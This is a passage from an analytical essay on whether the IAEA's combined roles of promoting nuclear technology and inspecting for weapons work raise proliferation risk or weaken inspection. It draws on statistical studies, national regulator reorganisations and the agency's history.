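India used more than one of the routes. It received a reactor from Canada, and Miller says it used its energy programme to justify building facilities that later made material for weapons. But Indian engineers built the reprocessing plant and designed the device, so the arms-control expert Joseph Cirincione, whom Hymans quotes, goes too far in saying of the Indian bomb, "We basically gave it to them." India also had a large scientific establishment and might eventually have built a suitable reactor on its own. The help presumably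 saved India time, but nobody can say how much.

The case is also weak evidence about the IAEA, because Canada and the United States supplied the reactor and the heavy water directly, without inspection. A country that receives an IAEA project has to accept safeguards on it.

Pakistan's case bears more directly on the IAEA's role, but the evidence is weaker. The claim that IAEA uranium projects helped Pakistan's weapons programme rests on interviews. It is plausible, because imported uranium usually comes with safeguards and a country that wants to avoid them needs its own ore. But Pakistan had far more important sources of help. Besides what Khan stole, Miller reports that China gave Pakistan enough highly enriched uranium for a few bombs in the early 1980s. Given that other help, even a reliable witness would struggle to say how much difference a prospecting project made.

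### Comparing countries that received help

Cases like these can show that assistance contributed to a bomb, but not whether countries with more assistance are generally more likely to build one. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb. The link was stronger for countries facing security threats. It also held for help often considered harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and he concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

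However, agreements don't always lead to deliveries. According to Miller, more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but didn't begin building a power reactor in the period he covered. A count of agreements may therefore partly measure a government's nuclear ambitions, and an ambitious government might both sign more agreements and be more tempted by weapons.

How suppliers choose recipients could also affect the result. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, used the same kind of data to study why countries give nuclear help, and found very little support for explanations based on norms and nonproliferation. If suppliers choose recipients for political reasons, those reasons may be related to the recipient's interest in a bomb. For example, a country with a dangerous neighbour might attract more help from the neighbour's enemies and also have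 more reason to want a bomb. Researchers can control for such threats only as well as they can measure them.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) soon criticised *Spreading Temptation* in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published in the same journal, and Fuhrmann took part in the exchange. Matthew Kroenig's own theory, in his book *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), is narrower. It concerns "sensitive" assistance, which Miller summarises as transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. Kroenig found that countries receiving such help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but he did not extend that conclusion to routine cooperation. His theory fits Israel, which built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help from the late 1950s.

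Other researchers have found neither effect. Hymans reports that Philipp Bleek found no support for Fuhrmann's claim or Kroenig's in his statistical models. In some of them, countries with more civil assistance were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek didn't believe assistance could have this effect and suspected that his models had left something out. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and took it more seriously, arguing that some recipients are too poorly organised to absorb the help they get. The estimated effect of assistance can switch between positive and negative depending on the model, so it is unwise to rely heavily on any one of them.

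None of this research deals directly with the dual mandate, because most of the help it covers went from one government to another. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's own technical cooperation projects. Their data cover 4,241 country-years (one country observed for one year) from 1972 to 2000. They expected some projects to make a weapons programme cheaper and so more likely, and found such a link for projects related to the fuel cycle.

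In their model, going from 0.7 fuel-cycle projects to 4.1 raises the predicted probability that a country will start a weapons programme from 0.14 per cent a year to 0.75 per cent. Over ten years at those rates, the probability would rise from about 1.4 per cent to about 7 per cent. The risk is about five times as high, but a country with many projects would still most likely not start a programme.

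For a state like Iran in 2000, the modelled rise in risk is 12 percentage points. The same help adds more risk there because other factors, such as Iran's rivalries, already make a weapons programme more likely. The figure is for a hypothetical Iran that had not yet started one, since Miller dates the start of the real programme to the war with Iraq in the 1980s.

Brown and Kaplow did not find the same link for other kinds of technical cooperation, as one would expect if assistance works by making a bomb easier to build. A project to treat cancer or control tsetse flies may train people to handle radioactive sources, but it doesn't bring a country much closer to bomb material. If countries that wanted weapons had been asking the agency for more of everything, the link should have appeared in medicine and farming too. The difference between types of project is therefore better evidence for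 this explanation than the overall size of the effect, although a government that wanted a bomb might well ask for fuel-cycle projects in particular.

That possibility makes the order of events important, and the agency's best-known uranium projects fit it well. North Korea began building the reactor that made its plutonium in about 1980, seven years before the IAEA started helping it look for uranium. Iran's weapons programme had also begun before the agency's project on extracting uranium from Iranian ore, which was planned for 1991 and 1992. The aid can't have prompted either decision, though it might have helped a programme that already existed. These two cases don't refute a statistical link based on many countries, but they show that a state may ask for help because it already has a weapons programme.

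The other difficulty is that so few weapons programmes exist to count. Miller's percentages for 1954 to 2000 imply that only about 15 began worldwide. Some, including China's and Israel's, began before 1972, so Brown and Kaplow presumably had fewer to work with. In nearly all of the sample's 4,241 country-years, no programme began. If historians revised the start dates of two or three programmes, the estimate could change a good deal.

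### Why a power programme might hold back a bomb

Miller studied nuclear power programmes, the largest and most expensive form of peaceful nuclear work, and counted a country as having one if it was operating or building a power reactor. Twenty-eight countries had a power programme at some point between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a weapon. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954, ten had a power programme at some stage of the pursuit, but five of those ten started their weapons programme first. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before it began pursuing weapons, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

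In Miller's simplest comparison, countries with a nuclear power programme started a weapons programme in 0.51 per cent of country-years from 1954 to 2000, compared with 0.20 per cent for countries without one. But these rates are based on few cases, about four starts in countries with a power programme and 11 in countries without. One of the four was Iran, where work on the power station had stopped because of the war with Iraq. When Miller counted only reactors that were already working, the difference reversed, to 0.17 per cent with a reactor and 0.25 per cent without.

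Countries that build nuclear power stations also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which would help them build bombs anyway. To account for this, Miller ran nine models with three measures of a power programme and various controls for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. None showed an effect that he could distinguish from zero, and seven suggested that power programmes reduced the risk. Among the models that controlled for wealth and industry, the one least favourable to his argument estimated that a power programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40 per cent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven.

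Miller's data are good evidence against the idea that power stations usually lead to bombs, but weaker evidence that they make no difference. A rough calculation from the four starts and the 11, before any controls, gives a 95 per cent range from slightly lower odds with a power programme to odds about eight times higher. That range includes the fivefold increase that Brown and Kaplow estimated for fuel-cycle projects. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power, though he points out that most of his estimates are small and negative.

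He also compared countries that had already decided to seek a weapon. Four of the nine with a power programme (44 per cent) acquired a weapon, as did three of the eight without (about 38 per cent). These figures count North Korea as having had no power programme, although an international consortium began building power reactors there in 2002, under a deal to freeze its plutonium programme. Work stopped the next year. If North Korea is counted as having had a power programme, the rates become 50 per cent with one and about 29 per cent without.

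Miller's explanation is that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder. Reactors are large, visible and usually under safeguards, and their operators deal constantly with foreign firms, so intelligence agencies have more to watch. He tested this on 60 declassified American assessments of countries seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 15 per cent of the time when the country had a power programme and 52 per cent of the time when it did not.

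The assessments were not much more accurate, though. American analysts overestimated a country's weapons programme 48 per cent of the time when it had a power programme and 15 per cent when it didn't. Power stations seem to have made analysts more suspicious but not better informed. That may still support Miller's argument, because suspicion also brings pressure. Among countries seeking weapons, those with a power programme faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years, compared with 9 per cent for those without. The sample of assessments may also be biased, since governments choose which documents to declassify.

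A government that wants to avoid attention can seek nuclear weapons without a power programme. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. In 1983 the CIA could identify no Iraqi weapons programme and thought that Iraq would need a substantial foreign-supplied reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. But when Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. Refusing to help a country with nuclear power may therefore close off the route to a bomb that outsiders can monitor most easily.

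Dependence on imports is the other restraint. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors. Taiwan and South Korea started weapons programmes and then began building nuclear power stations that relied on American supplies. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials said Taiwan had to accept American demands because nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Both countries gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. They also depended on the United States for their defence, so the threat to their fuel was only part of the pressure.

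Sweden shows how a nuclear power programme can first provide cover for a weapons programme and later restrain it. In the late 1940s Swedish planners intended to generate electricity and get plutonium for weapons as a by-product. But the reactors needed heavy water from the United States, which had supplied it for peaceful purposes. By 1963 the planners had also concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. These reactors produced plutonium less suitable for weapons and needed American fuel, which came with inspections. Sweden could have kept its weapons option only by making its electricity more expensive and less secure.

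This kind of leverage works only if suppliers are willing to use it. France faced no American sanctions for its bomb, which it built before the United States adopted a stricter policy in 1964. India and Pakistan faced sanctions in the late 1970s, but the United States waived them when it had other priorities. South African leaders had little reason to give up the bomb because they believed that sanctions over apartheid would continue anyway. The United States has also lost much of its market share. In 2017 American companies had won export sales for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, while Russia had become the dominant supplier.

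Another, simpler explanation for Miller's result may be that countries investing in nuclear power mostly want electricity. He controlled for the measurable reasons a country might want a bomb, but he accepts that he cannot rule out differences he didn't measure, and researchers cannot randomly assign power stations to countries to find out.

Counting only weapons programmes also misses countries that become able to build a bomb quickly and then stop. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had power programmes. He thinks detection and sanctions are a large part of why several of these countries stopped there. This is a much better outcome than 15 more nuclear-armed states, but the rest of the world still depends on those governments' continued restraint.

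### Scientists who leave

Assistance could even slow a weapons programme by helping its best scientists find work abroad. Hymans argues that foreign training and conferences bring scientists from developing countries to the attention of laboratories abroad, which then recruit them. He calls this a reverse transfer of technology. A country that sends 50 physicists overseas and gets 20 back may be further from a bomb than when it started, particularly if the most capable ones stay abroad.

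The scientists who return may also be harder to manage. Hymans uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, voice and loyalty, meaning leaving an organisation, complaining to it or accepting it as it is. A physicist with an international reputation has a lot to lose from years of secret work that she can't publish and that most of her colleagues abroad disapprove of. She can risk criticising her superiors because she could get a job elsewhere. Her superiors may respond by distrusting her and encouraging others to inform on her, which damages a project that depends on large teams working together.

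Hymans tests this on Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito, a case that ought to favour his opponents. The United States, the Soviet Union and European countries gave Yugoslavia generous nuclear help in the 1950s and 1960s, when there were few controls. It received three research reactors and reprocessing technology. In 1964 an official American estimate listed it among only 11 countries that could make nuclear weapons, or soon could, if they chose. Yugoslavia never built a bomb, and Hymans concludes that its scientists' foreign connections sped up the collapse of its nuclear programme.

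One country can't show how often this happens, and Hymans himself expects the effect mostly in developing countries with badly run programmes. India and China have enough scientists to lose some and carry on, so his theory is consistent with what happened at Trombay. He also hypothesises that Soviet assistance caused less emigration than Western assistance. Khan is an awkward exception, since he left Pakistan, made a career abroad and then went home with what he had learnt.

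If Hymans is right, the proliferation risk of the IAEA's fellowships depends on where the fellows end up. Former fellows do not have to report what they are doing, so the agency may hear nothing from either a fellow who settles in Canada or one who joins a secret laboratory at home. It therefore lacks the records that would best show whether its training adds to a country's nuclear workforce or drains it.

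### Which kinds of help carry a risk

Much of the disagreement comes from studies that measured different things.

| Work | Help or programme studied | Period | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements between governments | 1950–2000 | More countries seek and acquire weapons |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical cooperation projects | 1972–2000 | More countries seek weapons, for fuel-cycle projects only |
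| Miller | Power reactors operating or under construction | Mainly 1954–2000 | No clear effect on seeking or acquiring weapons |
| Hymans | Foreign help to one country | Yugoslavia under Tito | Foreign ties weakened the nuclear programme |

Miller accepts that cooperation agreements and IAEA projects may raise the risk even if power programmes do not. He suggests that small programmes attract less scrutiny and give outsiders less leverage, since losing a few IAEA projects is far less damaging than losing the fuel for a fleet of power stations, which could cripple an economy. This plausibly reconciles the findings, although nobody has tested it directly. It also means that a grant's size is a poor guide to its danger, since a modest training project may pass on useful skills without creating any dependence.

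Enrichment and reprocessing technology carries the clearest risk because it produces the material a bomb needs. The statistical evidence is disputed, and Yugoslavia failed to build a bomb despite receiving reprocessing technology, but the link is direct enough that suppliers have reason to be cautious without statistical proof. The risk from research reactors and general training is harder to judge. India got plutonium from a research reactor, while Yugoslavia had three and didn't build a bomb. The difference probably had more to do with the quality of their institutions and the determination of their governments than with the equipment.

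Power reactors that run on imported fuel seem less dangerous than their size suggests, as long as the suppliers would cut off a country that sought a bomb. The same reactor is riskier if the buyer can also enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, because a cut-off would then do the buyer less harm.

The evidence supports continued IAEA help with medicine and farming, where Brown and Kaplow found no comparable link with weapons programmes. It raises more concern about fuel-cycle projects, including the uranium exploration and mining that the agency still supports. The link is based on too few weapons programmes to justify a ban, but it does justify closer scrutiny of a request for uranium exploration than of one for a cancer clinic, especially when the applicant has no power stations to fuel.

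## Does a promoter make a weaker inspector?

Closer scrutiny of risky projects requires strict inspectors. Critics of dual mandates doubt that a body required to promote a technology will employ such inspectors or listen to them.

### Why an official might neglect inspection

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who gives a worker several tasks and can measure the results of some better than others. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which are harder to measure. This can happen even if the teachers are conscientious, because the plan rewards some of their work more than the rest.

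In a simple version of the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another. The employer can't see the effort, so she pays α₁ and α₂ for each unit of measured results. The worker then chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂),

where C is the personal cost of working. That cost depends only on total effort, so the worker puts all of it into whichever task pays more. To get some of both, the employer has to pay the same rate for each. But if she measures the second task badly, a high α₂ mostly rewards luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. The worse the measurement, the lower the best α₂, and α₁ has to come down with it. If she can't measure the second task at all, a fixed wage may be best, provided the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus.

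Suppose an official at a nuclear agency has ten hours to divide between projects and inspections. An hour on a visible project, such as a cancer clinic, earns her three units of credit, and an hour on an uneventful inspection earns one. She gets the most credit, 30 units, by spending all her time on projects. Suppose also that an hour on projects is worth three units to the member governments, while each of the first four hours of inspection is worth five, because it might expose a diversion, and further inspection is worth nothing. The governments would do best with six hours of projects and four of inspection, which are worth 38 units to them. But the official would then earn only 22 units of credit.

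Her superiors could raise the credit for inspection to three units, but they see only the hours she reports and can't tell how carefully she looked. Rewarding her for the violations she finds would encourage false alarms, and she would get nothing for careful work in countries with no violations.

If inspection has a separate staff and budget, inspectors no longer have to choose between inspections and projects. An inspector with four hours that nobody can move to projects earns one unit an hour by inspecting and nothing by staying idle, so the small reward may be enough to get the inspections done. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise conclude that each task should be one person's responsibility, and that an employer should group the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another.

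Separating promotion from inspection doesn't ensure careful inspection, though. Someone still has to decide whether inspection gets four hours or two, and if that person earns more credit from projects, they face the same temptation to favor them. The IAEA already has separate departments for aid and safeguards, so the problem there would lie mainly with the Director General and the Board.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a different reason for separating the two roles, based on how an organisation gathers evidence. Suppose one official has to research the case for and against a reactor project, and her superiors can reward her only according to what the Board decides. If she finds strong evidence on both sides, the two cancel out and the Board leaves things as they are, just as it would if she had found nothing. Once she has evidence for one side, she therefore has little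 reason to look for evidence for the other, and may hide it if she comes across it. With two officials, one arguing for the project and the other against, each gains by finding evidence for their own side. Each also has a reason to hide evidence that hurts that side, so the arrangement depends on the opponent being able to find it.

The IAEA has only part of such a system, because the governments that vote on aid proposals don't see the Safeguards Department's reviews of them. In *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able to Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, Patrick Roberts (2012) suggests that the promotional and safeguards staff could send separate reports to the Board and the Director General. Those leaders would then balance the two jobs themselves, which would make it easier to see who was responsible for the decision.

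### Four regulators that lost their promotional role

Several governments have separated promotion from regulation at home. These cases show what happened when governments removed the dual mandate suspected of causing leniency, though national regulators, unlike the IAEA, can usually fine a company or close a plant.

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained through the 1960s and early 1970s that its rules were too weak to prevent a disaster. In 1974 Congress gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to another agency, as the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan (2012) recounts in *Structured to Fail?*

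Five years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, reported evidence that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The President's Commission also found that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing plants to put safety first. If a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and finish licensing a plant without solving it.

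The NRC no longer had to promote nuclear power, but it still had to both issue licences and prevent accidents, and its licensing work was much more visible. A company waiting for a licence will complain if it is late, while nobody notices an accident that didn't happen. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem can therefore arise inside a body whose only job is regulation.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and once had a duty to promote it. After a fatal airline crash in 1996, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to give the FAA a single primary mission, "safety and only safety", according to a Senate debate in the Congressional Record. Congress passed the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* that October. Vote Smart's summary, *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996*, says the Act removed the FAA's role in promoting the airline industry.

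The change did not guarantee strict regulation. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a U.S. House committee later blamed weak FAA oversight as well as Boeing. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work to certify the aircraft. A regulator with too few experts may depend on the industry in this way whether or not it has a duty to promote it.

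The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the American seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Associated Press (2026) reports that critics accused the MMS of lax oversight, and that an official report in 2008 had found employees taking gifts from the energy industry. About a month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the agency's missions conflicted and announced that he would divide it. By October 2011 separate offices handled leasing, safety and revenue.

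A commission that investigated the disaster also found dangerous conflicts of interest in combining leasing with safety, according to the environmental group NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. But Carrigan doubts that collecting revenue made the MMS lenient. The revenue and offshore staffs worked in different places and had different skills. Congress mostly criticized how badly the agency collected revenue, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it had neglected safety to raise money. Congress let the MMS keep some of the rent from oil companies, but only on leases that weren't yet producing oil, so wanting more of that rent would have given the agency a reason to refuse permission to drill.

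The conflict between leasing and safety is more plausible, because a single group handled both and its staff worked closely together. But Carrigan attributes much of the agency's behaviour to presidents, Congress and the public, who wanted more domestic oil from the mid-1990s. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same pressure. Oil spills had been at historically low levels before 2010, but Carrigan points out that this may hide problems when disasters are rare and extreme. For the same reason, a few years without a disaster after a split wouldn't prove that the split had worked.

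In July 2026 the US government reversed part of the reform. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* put leasing and safety back into one bureau but kept revenue collection separate. The department argued that operational failures by companies were the main cause of the 2010 disaster, and that the split had created duplicate managers and computer systems. Even if company failures were the main cause, a stricter regulator might have prevented them. The department also did not compare accidents before and after the split. If Carrigan is right, the jobs it reunited conflicted more than the ones it kept apart.

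Democrats and environmentalists objected to the merger, Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*. The former executive director of the commission on the disaster called it a "stunning reversal" in E&E News' *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs*. The oil industry had long preferred a single agency, which might mean companies expect gentler treatment, or only that they dislike dealing with two offices. Senior Democrats have asked GAO to investigate whether the merger could weaken oversight, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office.

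When the Fukushima plant melted down in March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Critics blamed this arrangement for the regulator's cosy relationship with the power companies, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. A new Nuclear Regulation Authority, attached to the Environment Ministry, began work that September. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, the first such refusal under the new rules. This suggests real independence, but the old regulator might also have behaved differently after Fukushima, since Japan had adopted stricter standards and the public had become much more wary of nuclear power.

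### How mixed agencies perform in general

These four cases are a biased sample, since governments tend to reorganise a regulator after something has gone wrong. Carrigan tried to avoid this bias by comparing 144 US federal agencies, using the White House budget office's ratings of how well their programmes met their goals from 2002 to 2008. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 47.9 out of 100 on average, while the other 106 scored 56.9. The gap was about the same after he controlled for the agencies' funding and political leanings.

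This is evidence that mixed agencies perform worse, but it doesn't show that they sacrifice regulation. The mixed agencies scored 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest, a difference too small to matter. If promotion were crowding out regulation, the regulatory score should have been clearly lower. The ratings are also a rough measure, because agencies with a more conservative reputation scored higher under President George W. Bush, whose officials did the rating. In addition, only 11 of the 144 agencies did nothing but regulate.

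A later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that US agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or organisations. This explanation fits the IAEA rather well, since it can be helping a government while also inspecting it for violations.

Still, Carrigan doubted that dividing the MMS would do much to prevent another spill, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). He thought reformers focused too much on conflicting goals and too little on the need for coordination. The government had created the MMS in 1982 partly because two older agencies that shared the offshore work had duplicated some of it and overlooked the rest.

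### Iraq's secret programme and the inspection rules

The IAEA's worst failure as an inspector before 1991 was in Iraq. The Iraqis secretly enriched uranium and carried out reprocessing experiments at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad where the agency had facilities under safeguards. According to Roberts, they did this work in buildings that the inspection agreements did not cover. Inspectors could therefore do everything their schedule required without entering those buildings. Roberts credits the United States with discovering the programme just before the Gulf War, and the inspectors learnt the details only after the war gave them access.

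At the time, the agency saw its job as checking the material and plants a country had declared, and its routine inspections covered only declared sites. The agency could demand a special inspection if a country's information was inadequate, but it rarely did, because governments disliked the threat to their sovereignty.

So the failure was only partly due to missing legal powers. The NPT requires safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material, with no exception for material that a country fails to declare, but the agency and its members chose to apply that requirement narrowly. A promotional agency might make such a choice to avoid upsetting its clients, but governments also wanted to protect industrial secrets and keep inspectors from disrupting their plants. Those with the largest nuclear industries had the most to protect and the least need of aid.

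The way the agency measured its work may have made the problem worse. Its inspectors aimed to detect a missing bomb's worth of material before a country could turn it into a weapon. The agency estimated this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and about a year for low-enriched uranium. These targets suit declared material, which inspectors can check against a country's records, but they don't help to find a plant that was never declared. Roberts notes that the agency appeared to meet its targets in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya while all four were pursuing illicit work. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, even an inspectorate with no promotional duty has a reason to concentrate on visits to declared sites, which it can count, and neglect the search for secret ones.

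In May 1997 the Board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it has to report on more of its nuclear work, including research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. The agency still had a duty to promote nuclear energy when the Board approved these changes, so a dual mandate doesn't prevent governments from strengthening inspection. The dual mandate may have delayed them, but they also had their own reasons to wait.

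In 2004, while bringing the protocol into force, South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched uranium in experiments as recently as 2000 and had not reported the material. The government said the scientists had acted without telling senior officials. Routine inspection had missed the experiments, and South Korea disclosed them itself because the protocol widened what it had to report.

The new powers have limits. By 2012 the protocol was in force in 115 of the 181 countries with safeguards agreements. Countries that accept it may receive fewer routine inspections, and Roberts worries that a clever government could accept it, earn a clean report and then divert material. The amount of nuclear material under the agency's safeguards also grew fivefold from 1987 to 2010, while the number of days inspectors worked stayed roughly constant, in large part because members refused to let the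 budget grow.

### The criticism over nuclear safety

After accidents, critics have also accused the IAEA of playing down the dangers of the technology it promotes. The argument over deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident is a well-known example. In 2005 a group of UN bodies that included the IAEA projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths from radiation. Greenpeace published an estimate of about 93,000 the following year.

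Much of the difference between the estimates comes from who was counted. The lower figure covered about 600,000 of the most heavily exposed people. The higher one included people much further away who had received very small doses, and scientists disagree about whether anyone can reliably calculate deaths from doses that small. The critics' complaint about presentation was fair, because many readers took 4,000 to be the total for everyone. But the World Health Organization, which has no duty to promote nuclear power, also endorsed the lower figure, so it can be explained without promotional bias.

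After Fukushima, critics complained that the IAEA had been too deferential to Japan. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, replied that the agency was not a nuclear safety watchdog and that each country was responsible for the safety of its own plants. The agency publishes safety standards, but its experts review plants only when a government invites them. Amano's reply is a reasonable answer to the charge that the agency should have forced Japan to act, but a weaker one to the charge that its experts are too polite once they arrive, because they need no legal power to write blunter reports.

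Fischer notes that the agency gained a larger role in safety after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but Fukushima had less effect. In June 2011 Amano proposed that international experts check one in ten of the world's reactors over three years, but governments agreed only to voluntary reviews. Here the head of a promotional body asked for more inspection than its members would accept, which is hard to explain as promotional bias.

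### Can assistance make inspection better?

Defenders of a dual mandate argue that helping countries gives an inspector expertise, access and goodwill. The US Federal Reserve, which sets monetary policy and supervises banks, has faced a similar debate. After the 2008 financial crisis, its chairman Ben Bernanke and former chairman Paul Volcker told Congress that the Fed's expertise made it well suited to overseeing large banks. Defenders added that direct contact with banks helped it set monetary policy. Critics replied that it might go easy on struggling banks to hide its own mistakes. Congress left both jobs with the Fed but created a senior post for supervision to give that work more weight inside the organisation.

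Technical experience helps inspectors, because a person who has worked in a reprocessing plant is more likely to notice something wrong in one. But the IAEA does not help countries with reprocessing, and its promotional work on cancer and farming teaches its staff little about how to hide a bomb programme. It can instead hire experienced inspectors from national laboratories and the nuclear industry.

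Aid workers may also visit places that inspectors don't. But the agency's one clear success among the four cases was the discovery in North Korea, made by inspectors who had additional legal authority and American satellite images. The uranium project there doesn't seem to have contributed. In Iran an opposition group supplied the first evidence, and Libya announced its own programme.

Goodwill matters because inspectors usually need a government's cooperation to get in. Roberts compares them to door-to-door salesmen asking to enter a home. But an inspector who relies on goodwill has a reason to avoid demanding a special inspection, which could damage it. If aid made governments more open, recipients should accept stricter inspection more readily than similar countries without aid. The many recipients without an Additional Protocol offer little support for that idea, though some of them might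 have been less cooperative without the help.

### How to tell bias from a lack of authority

Former safeguards officials usually blame weak inspections on a lack of authority. Pierre Goldschmidt, who once ran the IAEA's Safeguards Department, said it did not have the legal powers it needed to fulfil its mandate. That is probably true, but inspectors would prefer this explanation to the suggestion that they were timid.

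| Evidence | If promotion makes inspectors lenient | If inspectors lack authority |
|---|---|---|
| Response to similar breaches | Gentler for countries with aid projects | Much the same with or without aid |
| Use of existing powers | Inspectors hold back where projects are at stake | Inspectors use their powers and reach the legal limit |
| Effect of new powers | They find little more than before | They soon find more |
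| Who stops an inquiry | Officials with an interest in the aid | The host government, or a Board citing the rules |

The known cases fit the last column better, though not perfectly. North Korea was receiving aid when the agency demanded a special inspection, and inspectors made the discovery that led to this demand after getting more authority. The Board eventually referred Iran, an aid recipient, to the Security Council, but not South Korea, which had a large nuclear industry and expressed no wish to hide anything once the protocol applied. Iran's breaches were more serious and it cooperated less, so the comparison is imperfect, but it doesn't show the Board protecting its aid programme.

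The rare use of special inspections is harder to explain, because the agency had the power to conduct them. Promotional bias may be the reason, or governments may dislike intrusive inspection. If it's the latter, a separate inspectorate answering to the same governments would be just as cautious. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know which special inspections the staff considered and dropped, who objected, and whether the country concerned had aid projects at the time. They would also need the safeguards reviews of aid proposals and a record of which warnings managers overruled. Little of this is public. Roberts found that outsiders could not even learn how much the agency spent on inspecting a particular country.

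## Has sharing nuclear benefits won the consent of states without the technology?

Inspectors can work only in countries that let them in. If assistance makes governments more willing to accept controls, a dual mandate may be worth some risk of spillover or lenient inspection. In *Inspectors for Peace*, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich (2022) argues that the IAEA's two jobs only appear contradictory, and that combining them was pivotal to the agency's legitimacy, acceptance and success.

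### Roehrlich's argument and its critics

Roehrlich worked in the IAEA's archives and interviewed former officials, including Directors General Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei. She found that in the early years governments were interested in the agency mainly for its technical assistance. The agency did not hire its first inspector until two years after its founding or carry out its first inspection until 1962, according to Davenport (2022), in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, a review of Roehrlich's book. By the time the NPT needed an inspectorate, assistance had helped the agency build a large and varied membership, so nonproliferation could look like more than a project of the two superpowers.

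Roehrlich also thinks the promotional work gave diplomats and scientists from hostile countries a reason to meet. The agency's claim to be purely technical made this easier. She calls this claim "a myth that everybody knew was a myth", but one the agency needed to do its job.

Several historians discussed the book in *Roundtable Review 15-24* (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024). Akira Kurosaki pointed out that Roehrlich judges the agency's success by its survival and acceptance, and doesn't ask whether it prevented any country from getting a bomb. He also asked how much assistance had mattered when governments decided to join the safeguards system and stay in it, and whether the agency would have stopped being an important forum if it had restricted access to the technology.

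Roehrlich replied that Kurosaki's question was mostly academic, because the Statute requires both jobs and some members regard the exchange of technology as the agency's main purpose. That explains why the IAEA couldn't drop assistance. But the question matters a good deal to anyone designing a new body, which doesn't yet have a statute or members who expect assistance.

The agency's growth doesn't settle the question either. Eighteen countries set it up in 1957 and it now has 180 members, but decolonisation created dozens of new countries in the same period, so almost any international body open to them would have grown.

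The word "legitimacy" is also a problem. Roehrlich writes that the agency has to offer countries "tangible benefits" to keep them in the safeguards system. This suggests that countries stay more for the benefits than because they believe the agency has the right to make rules.

### The dispute over safeguards in the 1950s

The negotiations to create the IAEA divided rich and poor countries even more than East and West, Roehrlich said in a talk summarised in *Inspectors for Peace* (2023) by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. Many newly independent countries thought international safeguards resembled the imperial paternalism they had just escaped. India, independent for less than ten years, spoke for developing countries, some of which called safeguards "great power imperialism".

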